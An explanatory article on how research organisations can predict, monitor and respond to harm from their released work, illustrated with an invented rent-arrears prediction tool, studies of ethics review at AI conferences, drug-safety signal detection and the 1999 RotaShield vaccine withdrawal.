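# Adaptive research strategy under downside risk: how a research organisation can monitor the harm its work does and change course

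## Why research organisations need a way to change course

Universities, think tanks, charities and company laboratories release research expecting it to do good. Some of it also does harm, and the organisation responsible can often still correct a dataset, restrict access to a tool, rewrite a briefing or stop funding a line of study. Adaptive research strategy is the practice of preparing for such cases by monitoring the effects of research after release and revising plans in response. Much of the method comes from fields such as vaccine safety and environmental management, where people have to act before they know all the consequences.

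### The basic terms

A *downside risk* is the chance that an action meant to do good has harmful effects or turns out harmful overall. This definition is close to the one used by Convergence Analysis, which began in 2017 as a research collaboration on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and later became an institute for research on AI scenarios. Someone who bakes a cake for colleagues runs a small downside risk, because one of them may have a nut allergy. The risk exists before anyone eats the cake. Convergence Analysis points out that a downside risk lowers an action's expected value (the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is) but doesn't necessarily make the action a mistake.

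A research organisation needs separate words for what it makes and what then happens in the world. An *output* is anything it releases, such as a paper, dataset, tool, briefing or public statement. *Reception* is who takes the output up, how they understand it and what they use it for. A *consequence* is a change in the world that follows from the reception. Suppose a walking club prints a map of a little-used coastal path. The map is the output. The reception is that a travel writer finds the map, assumes the path is an easy stroll and recommends it to families with pushchairs. The consequence, which nobody could have predicted from the map alone, is that by August parked cars block the lane and a farmer cannot get his tractor out.

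Organisations often measure the first of these and believe they have measured the last. *Measuring Societal Impact for Convergent Research*, from SESYNC, an environmental research centre in the United States, observes that most measures of "impact" count products, such as citations, journal prestige and an author's publication record. A harmful output can score well on all of these measures.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread of true information. It leaves out false information because many of the ways in which falsehoods hurt people are obvious. For example, a burglar may know where a family keeps its money and when the family will be home. The dangerous information may be a detailed specification, a general idea, or something already in print that somebody draws fresh attention to. Convergence Analysis says that a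 paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, it recommends the label "potential information hazard", because otherwise all of biology would count as an information hazard.

Information hazards and downside risks overlap, but they are not the same. The cake carries a downside risk but conveys no information. A neighbour who tips off the burglar on purpose creates an information hazard but hardly a downside risk, because he meant the harm. The walking club's map, which was accurate and well meant, carried both.

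### An invented example

A hypothetical housing institute wants emergency aid to reach families before they lose their homes. Its researchers build a tool that predicts which households will fall behind on rent. They publish it free, on a website and as code that anyone can download, so that councils and charities can contact those households early. Some councils and charities do, but some landlords also use the tool to screen applicants and refuse those with a high predicted risk.

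The tool is the research output here, and both charity workers and landlords use it. To the extent that its predictions are accurate, the harm comes from true information, and the same accuracy makes the tool useful to both groups. The institute did not intend any of the refusals, though it might have anticipated them.

Whether the refusals count as harm depends on whose interests are considered, since a landlord who avoids a run of unpaid rent is better off. The institute can decide by referring to its purpose, which was to keep people housed. Other cases are harder to settle. For example, a commenter on the blog of PRIM&R, an American association for people who work in research ethics, recalled a discussion that made clear that some ethics board staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. An organisation that intends to monitor harm therefore has to say beforehand what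 it will treat as harm, and to whom.

### Why one review before publication is not enough

Many research institutions already review studies before they begin, but usually to protect the people who take part. In the United States, ethics committees called institutional review boards do this, and the rules bar them from weighing the risks of what others may do with the findings. Elisa Hurley, the executive director of PRIM&R, suggests that it may be time to revisit these rules. A board reviewing the rent tool would ask how the institute obtained and stored the tenants' records, but it would not consider the families whom landlords later turned away. One of Hurley's readers disputes that the rules are so tight, arguing that boards must already weigh the importance of the knowledge a study is likely to produce, and that this importance could be negative. Stanford University has gone further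 with its Ethics and Society Review, which makes funding for AI research conditional on the researchers considering and addressing its possible social harms.

A wider remit would help. If a Stanford-style panel had reviewed the rent tool, someone on it would probably have thought of landlords. But the panel could not have known how many landlords would adopt the tool, or whether they would treat a risk score as one consideration among several or as decisive, because landlords would only make those choices after the review.

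How people understand an idea also changes as they pass it on. Convergence Analysis argues that ideas tend to drift towards simpler, more striking versions because people remember and repeat those more readily. Its main example is 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that popularised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. 80,000 Hours always thought that only a minority of people should do this, but the public came to see it mainly as the organisation that tells people to earn to give. 80,000 Hours says this put off some people who would otherwise have been interested. The theory is speculative, as Convergence Analysis concedes, and one organisation's view of its own reputation cannot establish it. But the example shows how a reviewer could approve every sentence of a text and still miss the version that most people end up hearing. In the invented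 case, a guide that says a household "may need support if its income falls" could reach a landlords' forum as "bad payer".

An organisation cannot take back some kinds of research once they are released, which makes an error at the review more serious. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that one well-meaning scientist could "irretrievably release" a dangerous technical detail. Even a decision not to publish may not keep the work secret. In a scenario from *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a team accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV, and nearly all its members think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

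Attempts to take information back can also make matters worse. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by his account, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Even when people remember a retraction well, the retracted information often continues to influence their reasoning, according to research quoted by Convergence Analysis.

The rent tool is a less extreme case than a pathogen. The institute can take down its website at any time, and landlords who used only the web page will have to go back to their old methods. But downloaded copies will still work, and a software company that now knows such predictions are possible could build its own version. Release is partly reversible in this case and hardly reversible in others, which is one reason to delay it when in doubt.

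A review at the point of publication also comes late, because the researchers already have the result. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that existing security approaches in biology are poorly suited to hazardous information, citing cases such as the mousepox and H5N1 influenza experiments. They recommend that scientists anticipate the hazard before they do the work. For the institute, that would have meant asking about landlords while it was still choosing what to predict.

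### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, gave this difficulty its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, when people could still control it, they do not know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

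A technology becomes harder to control because people come to rely on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival build up around it and obstruct later controls. These groups may mean no harm. If the institute withdrew the rent tool after two years, complaints would come from a letting agency that had built the scores into its application form and from the charity whose caseworkers used the scores to plan their week.

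Collingridge's argument was about technologies, and only part of it applies fully to research. His cases included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He held that such technologies resist correction because they take years to build, come in large units, require a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. A paper or a piece of software has few of these features, and its authors can revise it easily. The half of the dilemma that concerns control therefore applies to research with less force, except where copies have spread beyond the authors' control or users have come to depend on the work. The half that concerns knowledge applies fully, because the institute knows as little about its future landlords as an engineer in 1950 knew about the politics of reactor waste.

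Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the remedies. One remedy is *corrigibility*, the ease with which people can find and correct a mistaken decision. Another is a low *control cost*, the cost of correcting a decision once it proves wrong. Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, since less is lost if they fail. He also recommended keeping several options available, so that no single one becomes indispensable. If the institute in the example had run the rent tool only on its own server, for registered users, the tool would have been less convenient and reached fewer people, but the institute could have changed it for everyone at once. It gave up most of that power by offering the code for download.

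Collingridge also wanted scrutiny to continue for as long as debate remained possible, even for technologies that had already become entrenched. He distrusted reliance on a few experts. In the 1930s, the findings of the leading authority on environmental lead came to fix a mistaken limit for safe exposure, which is a reason not to leave the people who built the rent tool as the only judges of its effects. But as Genus and Stirling note, Collingridge never explained how to identify the affected parties in advance, or how to give them real influence over the decision. This gap is serious for research organisations because a family refused a flat has probably never heard of the tool, so it will not complain to the institute.

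Some critics find the contrast between early and late too simple. Genus and Stirling report the view that much of the useful work happens in midstream, while people are still deciding what a technology is for. This seems right for most research outputs. There is usually a period when the first effects have begun to show and the work is still fairly easy to change. An organisation can lengthen that period by noticing effects sooner and by releasing its work in forms it can still alter.

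### The steps of a response

The response to a possible harm has six steps: predict, detect, attribute, decide, respond and re-plan. Before release, the institute predicts how the rent tool could hurt someone and writes down what it would expect to see if that were happening, such as letting agents among the registered users. After release, it tracks these signs to detect unusual readings. An unusual reading proves little by itself, because landlords refused poor applicants long before the tool existed. To attribute harm to the tool, the institute judges how many of the refusals would not have happened, or would have happened later, without its work. It then decides whether the evidence has reached the level at which it had committed to act. If so, it responds, perhaps by correcting the tool or restricting access to it. Finally, it re-plans by asking whether the episode changes what it should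 study next, and it makes new predictions for the new plan.

The routine can be simple. BetterEvaluation's *Outcome monitoring in large multi-stakeholder research programmes* describes how PRISE, a research programme that ran across several countries, used reflection sessions based on plain questions: what had worked in its dealings with stakeholders over the past six months, what had not, and what the programme should change. Those questions concern engagement, so a programme could answer them all favourably while its work was harming people it had never dealt with. A session meant to catch harm would also need a question about who might be worse off, and someone assigned to find out.

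The institute can respond with smaller or larger changes to its work. It can change how it releases the tool, for instance by giving access only to councils and charities that agree not to pass on the scores. It can change the method so that the tool predicts arrears for neighbourhoods instead of individual households, which would make it somewhat less precise for aid workers but nearly useless to landlords. Or it can change its research priority, stop predicting arrears, and study why emergency aid takes so long to arrive.

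Convergence Analysis' *Four components of strategy research* draws a roughly similar distinction, separating research on values, strategy and tactics from implementation. A new priority is a matter of strategy, or how best to reach a high-level goal, while a new method belongs to tactics and a new form of release to implementation. An organisation that confuses these levels may change too much or too little. If open access were the only fault, the institute would lose a useful line of research by closing it. But a registration form would only postpone the problem if any household-level prediction of arrears will eventually reach landlords. Changing the form of release may take days, whereas changing a priority can leave trained staff and half-finished data without a use, so organisations will be tempted to change only the release even when the problem is the choice of question.

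## Predicting harm before work is released

A *harm pathway* is a stated chain of steps by which an output could lead to a harm. The writer names the user, the use and the injured party, sets out the steps in between, and gives each step an *indicator*, something observable that should change if the step is happening. A warning that only said "landlords might misuse the tool" would be of little use to the housing institute, because nobody could check it without knowing what the landlords would do with a score, who would suffer and how the institute would find out.

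### A pathway for the rent tool

In the invented case the user is a letting agent, the use is screening applicants for a flat, and the injured party is a family whom the agent would otherwise have accepted. Four things have to happen before the family suffers:

1. Letting agents find the tool. The institute would notice agencies among the people who register on its website, or a discussion of the tool on a landlords' forum.
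2. Agents look up applicants. In the website's logs this would appear as several households checked within a few days for the same vacant flat.
3. Agents refuse people because of their scores. Housing charities could make a note whenever a client reports that an agent mentioned a score.
4. The refused families fail to find a comparable home. Councils' figures on how long families stay in temporary accommodation should then rise.

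The first two indicators are quick and inexpensive to collect, but they show only that agents are using the tool. The figures on temporary accommodation measure the harm much more directly, but they arrive months late and also change with rents and benefit rules. The website's logs don't record any use of downloaded copies. Any one indicator could fail, so the institute needs one at each step.

Writing out the steps also helps staff estimate how likely the harm is. Suppose the institute's staff think there is a 90% chance that agents find the tool in its first year. If agents do, staff put the chance that some look up applicants at 60%, the chance that this leads to refusals at 70%, and the chance that some refused families then end up in worse housing at 90%. The chance of the whole chain is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 34%. All four figures are guesses, so the result is only as reliable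 as they are. But a colleague who thinks 34% is too low now has to say which step she disputes, and the first few months of use will test at least two of the guesses. Multiplying the chances is also a useful check on vivid stories, because adding detail never makes a story more likely, even if it makes it more convincing.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applies methods from safety engineering to catastrophic risks from AI. It gives the formula Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, where the multiplication sign means only that the factors interact. The hazard is the source of danger, exposure is the extent to which people come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. For the rent tool, the hazard is a score that singles out a household. Exposure depends on how many applicants agents look up, and the most vulnerable families are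 those with no savings and no relatives to stay with. The institute could reduce the hazard by publishing coarser scores, exposure by limiting access, and vulnerability by helping refused applicants to challenge a score.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn that not every danger follows a simple chain of events, because many failures come from feedback loops and from background conditions such as competitive pressure. The rent tool could easily produce a loop. A refused family moves into expensive short-term housing and falls behind on the rent. Those arrears enter the data the institute uses to update the tool, which makes the original score look correct. A pathway that ended at the refusal would leave out this loop, so the institute should also ask what each harm might feed back into.

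### The register

Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact*, offer a template for predicting harm. They developed it with 25 industry researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or responsible computing. Researchers who fill it in consider harm from deliberate abuse, and also from intended use and accidental misuse, which they might otherwise overlook.

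The rent tool could do harm in all three ways. A council might use it as the institute intended and give emergency aid only to households with high scores, so a family the tool missed would get nothing. A caseworker might misread a 30% risk as a forecast of default and press the family to move somewhere cheaper. A lender might abuse the tool by finding high-scoring households and offering them loans at ruinous interest rates. The letting agent is harder to classify, because he screens people deliberately but means them no harm. Which category the institute puts him in matters little, as long as it includes him in one.

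The template has 16 questions. Towards the end, researchers judge how likely each harm is, how large and concentrated it would be, and how soon it might appear, and then plan what to do about it. An expert Deng and colleagues consulted said researchers may leave a precaution to someone else but must state clearly who. The institute could fit similar judgements on one page. Both the register below and the tool are invented.

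| Pathway | Likelihood in first year | Severity | Reversibility | Indicator | Person responsible | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting agents refuse applicants with high scores | 34% | High | Low once copies spread | Agencies among registered users; refusals that mention a score | Partnerships manager | 3 months after release |
| Councils aid only high scorers, and families the tool misses get nothing | 50% | High for a few families | High: councils can change the rule | Aid applications refused for a low score | Head of research | 6 months after release |
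| Caseworkers read a risk as a certainty | 40% | Moderate | High: the institute can rewrite the guide | Interviews with ten caseworkers | Training officer | 3 months after release |
| Lenders target high-scoring households | 10% | High | Low: debts outlast the tool | Reports from debt-advice charities | Legal adviser | 1 month after release |
| Refusals cause arrears, and new data then confirm the scores | 15% | High, but slow to appear | Moderate: the institute can return to older data | Arrears among families who were refused a flat | Data manager | Before each update |

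Reversibility has its own column because a single risk score would hide it. A 10% chance of debts that outlast the tool may deserve more precaution before release than a 40% chance of a misunderstanding that a new paragraph in the guide would fix. The institute would also decide beforehand the level of each indicator at which it should act.

### Review while the plan can still change

The best time to write such a register is before the researchers collect their data. This was one of the six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups. It advised research leaders to review possible consequences early and to commend researchers who identify bad ones. It advised researchers to discuss consequences routinely, and to report in their papers the likely consequences,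 the size of their contribution and the computing power they used. It also advised conferences and journals to assess how seriously authors had engaged with consequences, and to set up a separate process for deciding whether a paper was too dangerous to publish.

Partnership on AI expected researchers in the same area to list the same broad dangers, so it told them to concentrate on what their own work added and cite existing discussions of the rest. Landlords could already run credit checks before the rent tool existed, so its authors should ask what changes when a prediction of arrears is free and anyone can download it. The white paper also acknowledged a worry that public discussion of risks could give ideas to malicious people, so the institute might reasonably leave the row about lenders unpublished.

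Stanford's Ethics and Society Review gives researchers a stronger reason to take part, because their funding depends on it. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the review's first year. Applicants set out their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They then state principles for reducing those risks and show how the research design applies them. The organisers added this second step because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

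At least two academics from different fields read each proposal. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work. They acknowledged that oppressive employers might use the sensors for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The researchers replied mainly about protecting data and said little about what might happen once a company sold the technology. They then agreed to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although it does little to restrain employers who don't read the papers.

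The panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked for at least one further response from the applicants on 16 of them, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 smaller projects, its members raised an ethical issue that the applicants had left out. Lead researchers from 23 of those projects answered a survey, and in 58% of the responses they credited the review with some influence on the project's design. Interviews with 16 grant holders suggested less influence. Four could name a concrete change, including one who reconsidered the project's central question. Another thought the review might have changed something if the team had not already collected its data.

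These results are encouraging but weak. Bernstein and colleagues had no measure of what the researchers would have done without the review, and a few applicants had chosen the grant programme partly because of the review. The organisers also wrote the evaluation, although outsiders conducted the interviews.

The evidence for the industry template is thinner. Deng and colleagues gave 15 research interns at one large American technology company a week to complete it for a current project. The interns spent an average of 81 minutes on it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its help in identifying negative impacts at 4.07 and its help in preparing a response at 3.67. One intern had assumed that their technology for blind people could do no harm, but planned to update the design after finding consequences they had never considered. All 15 would recommend the template, but eight were neutral or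 negative about using it again themselves, partly because of its length. Deng and colleagues did not analyse what the interns wrote, because the projects were unpublished, so the ratings show that the interns found the exercise useful but not whether they identified the right harms.

### Review at the point of publication

Conferences can reach far more researchers than a single university can, but they reach them later. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, including possible harm. Official guidance was limited, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The fullest analysis, *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), covers all 1,898 statements from that year. Deng and colleagues summarise its findings on the quality of the reflections as "spotty at best". *That's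 important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier analyses of the statements, which found that authors also rarely said who should prevent the harms they described.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a question in a longer checklist. Under the guidance, reprinted in *ReviewGuard* (2026), authors should point out any direct path from their work to a harmful application. Those who improve image generation should mention faked images, but those who speed up neural networks in general need not. This saves theorists some pointless speculation, but it also lets authors dismiss the question quickly. For example, the answer in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) is a single sentence denying any direct societal impact. That may well be correct, but an author who had not thought about the question could give the same answer.

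Some conference organisers supply a ready-made statement about potential consequences that authors may copy word for word. The template text in *Tool-Genesis* (2026) includes one, which acknowledges many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here", though the organisers encourage authors to consider whether their work needs more. Funding applicants have little incentive to bring up harm because funders' criteria tend to mention only public benefit, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021).

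Reviewers can also object to a paper on ethical grounds. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to such papers afterwards. They chose ICLR, another large AI conference, because it publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Reviewers there had flagged 2,498 submissions for ethics review since 2022, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team found 446 of these that later reappeared in public, and compared the submitted and public versions of each.

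In 217 of the 446, the team found no change related to the reviewer's concern. In another 153, the authors mainly changed how they discussed the problem. They changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17%), for example by removing personal identifiers or restricting access to data. The team also read 25 complete review histories and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection.

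The 17% figure may understate the effect of flags, because Nishi and colleagues could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and they left out accepted papers, whose authors may have had more reason to comply. It may also overstate the effect, because without a comparison group of unflagged papers they can't show that the flags caused the 76 changes. Ethics flags cover matters such as privacy and research practice as well as harmful applications, so the figure isn't specific to harm after release. Even so, these results are hard to read as a success for late review. Nishi and colleagues recommend an earlier ethics submission and a rule requiring authors to disclose past flags when they resubmit elsewhere.

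### How much researchers can foresee

Earlier or stricter review may not help much if researchers are poor at foreseeing harm. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists in applied fields at ten North American universities. All 20 thought it important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had encountered some in their own work, yet none looked for them proactively or had used the existing brainstorming tools. They blamed the pressure to publish quickly and the lack of an established method. Some relied on ethics boards to catch problems outside the boards' remit, and others assumed that well-meant research needed less scrutiny. The builders of the rent tool could easily have made the same assumption, since they set out to keep people housed.

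Twenty interviews cannot show how common these habits are, but they suggest that researchers fail to predict some harms because they don't look for them. The Stanford results also suggest this, since panellists with no stake in the projects quickly found issues that the applicants had missed. These studies don't show how well people predict harm, because none checked whether the listed harms later happened or whether worse, unlisted ones did. One of the computer scientists thought it "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" before seeing a system in use. That researcher's team had released a demonstration expecting little interest, and members of the public then submitted more than a million inputs designed to make it fail.

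The best reply to the sceptic is that the exercise mainly produces a list of things to watch. Partnership on AI did not expect researchers to identify every possible harm, and an expert consulted by Deng and colleagues advised continued monitoring because some harms become evident only later. On this view, even if the 34% estimate for letting agents is badly wrong, the row is still useful because it gives the partnerships manager a reason to check the registrations after three months. The reply does not justify boilerplate, such as a statement that research may have "many potential societal consequences", because it doesn't identify anything to watch.

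Prediction doesn't help with harms that nobody imagined. Do and colleagues interviewed a researcher who learned of a problem from strangers' comments on Reddit and later changed research topic because of it. The institute should therefore add a final row to its register with the pathway left blank, and name someone to read the complaints that fit no other row.

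## Detecting harm after release

After the housing institute releases the rent tool, it will quickly learn that people are using it, but it may take much longer to learn that the tool has hurt someone. Even with its register of predicted harms, the institute has to decide where to look for harm and how much to trust what it finds.

### Sources of evidence

Most of the evidence an organisation can easily collect is about how people received its work, and much less is about the work's consequences. The table compares seven sources of evidence for an output like the rent tool. The delays it lists are rough judgements.

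| Source | What it can show | How late it arrives | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic citations | Which researchers build on the work | A year or more, since someone must first write and publish a paper | Landlords, caseworkers and anyone else who doesn't publish research |
| Citations in policy documents | That officials know of the work and may be acting on it | Months to years | Officials who use the work without citing it, and private firms |
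| Media coverage | How outsiders understand the work | Days to months | Users whose activities no journalist finds interesting |
| Download and usage records | How many people use the tool and, if they must register, who they are | Almost none | People who use a copy, and everyone the users make decisions about |
| User interviews | What people do with the tool, and why | Weeks to months | Users who decline to talk, and families who never used the tool |
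| Incident reports from users and partner organisations | The circumstances of a particular harm | Days to months after someone notices it | Victims whose injury nobody recognises or wants to admit |
| Complaints from injured people | What the harm meant to the person who suffered it | However long it takes the person to connect the harm with the tool | People who have never heard of the tool or are afraid to complain |

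Citation counts are a poor warning of harm, even when they arrive in time, because critical papers add to them too. Usage records are available sooner, but they don't show what happens after use. In *Failures in impact evaluation*, Jancovich, Pitches and Stevenson (2025) examine their own project, FailSpace, which developed ways for British arts organisations to discuss failure. More than 2,000 people downloaded its toolkit, and readers had accessed its book 38,000 times by May 2023. But 52% of the workshop attendees who replied to the team's survey had used the method only for private reflection, without involving colleagues. The project was meant to change organisations, and the download figures could not show that it had often failed to do so.

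Interviews can fill this gap if they ask about specific conduct. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems in everyday use, warns that surveys of executives about the returns on AI probably capture expectations more than real changes in operations. It recommends translating a worry into observable behaviour. For example, if a school worries that teachers rely too heavily on a chatbot, evaluators look for changes in how teachers review its content and whether they defer to its judgement. Similarly, the institute could ask a letting agent to describe the last five applicants he turned away, which would reveal more than asking whether he finds the tool useful.

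CREAF, an ecological research centre in Spain, writes in *But, what if the research impacts are not always good news?* that the first signs of an unexpected effect often come from outside academia, from managers, administrators and affected communities. CREAF gives no figures for this, but it is plausible for the rent tool. A homelessness officer who sees thirty families a month could notice a new reason for refusals well before anyone at the institute.

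Families harmed by the tool can describe the harm best, but they are the least likely to report it. A complaint form on the institute's website would reach few of them. The institute could require registered agents to tell applicants when they have used a score and where to object. It could also accept complaints from charities for their clients, and have someone outside the tool's development team read them. Landlords with downloaded copies could ignore the notice requirement, so the institute would still need charities to report harm.

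Some harms produce no complaints. CREAF gives the example of CFCs, gases that industry adopted in the 1930s as safe replacements for toxic and flammable refrigerants. In 1974, a study in *Nature* linked them to the destruction of the ozone layer. Refrigerator owners could not have noticed this damage. Detecting such harms takes research designed to look for them.

### Screening for a signal

Suppose reports of refusals reach the institute. Some of those families would have been refused anyway, so the institute needs a way to tell whether the number is unusual. Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, but the regulators usually don't know how many people took the drug without trouble. They look for a *signal*, a pattern of reports unusual enough to investigate but not yet proof of harm.

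Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed a simple method and tried it on the Yellow Card database, which holds British reports of suspected drug reactions. They divided the reports into four groups:

| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

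The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the event's share of the reports in each row:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

A PRR of 1 means the event makes up the same share of reports for this drug as for the others. Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal if there were at least 3 cases, the PRR was at least 2 and chi-squared was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the underlying share were the same for this drug and the others. Chance alone produces a value above 4 a little less than one time in twenty. Analysts still use the rule. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, which screened Japanese reports on antibiotics, applied it with an extra correction for testing many combinations of drug and reaction.

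The institute can adapt the method by counting uses instead of reports. In the invented case, it tracks 200 uses of the rent tool and finds that 12 ended with a landlord refusing a tenant. It also tracks 1,000 uses of its other tools, such as a benefits calculator and a map of empty homes, and finds 20 refusals. So a is 12, b is 188, c is 20 and d is 980:

PRR = (12/200) / (20/1,000) = 0.06 / 0.02 = 3

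With N as the total number of uses, 1,200, the chi-squared calculation is:

χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)] = 1,200 × 8,000² / (200 × 1,000 × 32 × 1,168) ≈ 10.3

Some analysts correct for small counts, as in *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs*, and this lowers the result to 8.8. The rent tool passes all three tests with or without the correction, so the institute has a signal.

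The organisation doesn't yet have proof that the tool caused any refusals. The most obvious alternative explanation is that each tool has different users. Landlords refuse tenants whatever software they use, and they have little reason to open a benefits calculator. Drug safety has a similar difficulty, because people who take a medicine are often already ill. When Evans and colleagues applied their rule to 15 newly marketed drugs, it produced 481 signals. The rule was good at finding real reactions, since on further evaluation 70% of the signals were side effects that doctors already knew about. Another 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease. Only the remaining 17%, which needed more investigation, were possible discoveries.

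Changes in reporting can also create a false signal. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) lists several causes, including publicity about an unfounded fear and duplicate reports of the same case. If a newspaper runs a story about landlords and the rent tool, charities will start asking clients about scores, and two charities may report the same family. The comparison can hide a real harm too. If landlords had also been misusing the map of empty homes, so that the other tools led to 60 refusals instead of 20, the PRR would have fallen to 1 and the 12 families' refusals would have looked normal.

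The institute would next check the 12 cases individually and compare landlords' uses of the rent tool with their uses of the institute's other tools. Determining whether the tool caused the refusals needs different methods.

The European Medicines Agency warns that a very low threshold produces more false alarms than staff can investigate, while a very high one delays or prevents the discovery of real reactions. The agency says the choice of thresholds affects performance far more than the choice of statistic. It adds that analysts often use the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, because this automatically allows for small numbers. For the rent tool, the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 6, so even the lower end is above 1. If the institute had seen only 3 refusals in 50 uses, the PRR would still be 3, but the interval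 would start at about 0.9, so the case for a signal would be much weaker.

Screening of this kind can detect harm earlier. Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (2010) describes a study in which the European Medicines Agency applied its statistical method to past reports. The method would have detected the problem significantly earlier than routine monitoring in about 54% of the cases where a clinically important reaction had been identified. The agency was evaluating its own system, and it had a very large database. A research organisation that receives a dozen reports a year will often do better to read each one.

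### The RotaShield case

RotaShield was the first vaccine that American regulators licensed against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Each year at the time, the virus put about 50,000 young children in American hospitals and killed an estimated 600,000 worldwide. The vaccine's withdrawal within 14 months of licensing shows how a weak early sign of harm can develop into strong evidence.

The hint came from trials of the rotavirus vaccine, in which some children developed intussusception, a blockage that occurs when one part of the bowel folds into another. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a July 1999 report by the CDC, the US public health agency, lists 5 cases among 10,054 vaccinated children and 1 among 4,633 children in the control groups. The rate was more than twice as high among the vaccinated, but with only six cases the difference could easily have been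 chance. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the trials were not designed to assess this risk.

Regulators licensed the vaccine on 31 August 1998 and prepared to monitor it for intussusception. The package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect. Staff created a search term for it in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the national database where doctors, manufacturers and families report possible side effects. The licence also required the manufacturer to pay for a safety study at Kaiser Permanente, a health-care provider in northern California.

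CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, a retrospective account from 2004, records that VAERS received 10 reports of intussusception after RotaShield between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999, compared with 4 after other vaccines in the previous eight years. Most of the infants in the RotaShield reports had fallen ill after their first dose and within a week of vaccination. CDC asked Kaiser for its data, began two larger studies, and alerted its vaccine advisory committee on 17 June.

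The 15 reports made by early July were not an unusual total in themselves. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by 1 June. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals admitted about 51 of every 100,000 infants with intussusception each year. At that rate, 14 to 16 infants would develop it by chance in the week after one of those doses. VAERS had 11 comparable cases, slightly fewer than expected.

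CDC was worried because it knew that many cases are never reported to VAERS. It later estimated that about half of the cases after RotaShield had gone unreported, so the 11 reports would represent roughly 22 cases. This probably explains why CDC put the reported cases within the expected range in July 1999 but in 2004, after allowing for under-reporting, described the number as higher than expected.

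Two other sources gave similar evidence. At Kaiser, after adjustment for age, infants were 5.7 times as likely to develop intussusception in the week after a dose as infants who had never had the vaccine. The confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50, so the result was compatible with no effect. In Minnesota, 5 of the 18 infants with the condition had received the vaccine, all within the two weeks before they fell ill, and the rate in the first week was close to Kaiser's. CDC acknowledged that the evidence was inconclusive but found the agreement between the three sources troubling. Better data would arrive within months, and the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country. On 16 July CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination until at least November, and the manufacturer stopped distributing the vaccine.

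The two larger studies confirmed that the vaccine increased the risk of intussusception. One compared 429 infants who had suffered intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who had not, and found that the risk three to seven days after the first dose was 37 times as high as it was without the vaccine. The other followed 463,277 children and found that the risk in the same period was 30 times as high. Both estimates were imprecise, but even the lower ends of their confidence intervals were above 8. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer recalled the vaccine in October, and the advisory committee withdrew its recommendation on 22 October.

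By the end of 1999, VAERS had received reports of 112 infants who had fallen ill before mid-August. Many of them had presumably been ill already when the database held only 15 reports, and were reported later because of the publicity. The withdrawal also had a drawback, because new rotavirus vaccines took another eight years of research to reach licensing, according to *Rotavirus Vaccines*.

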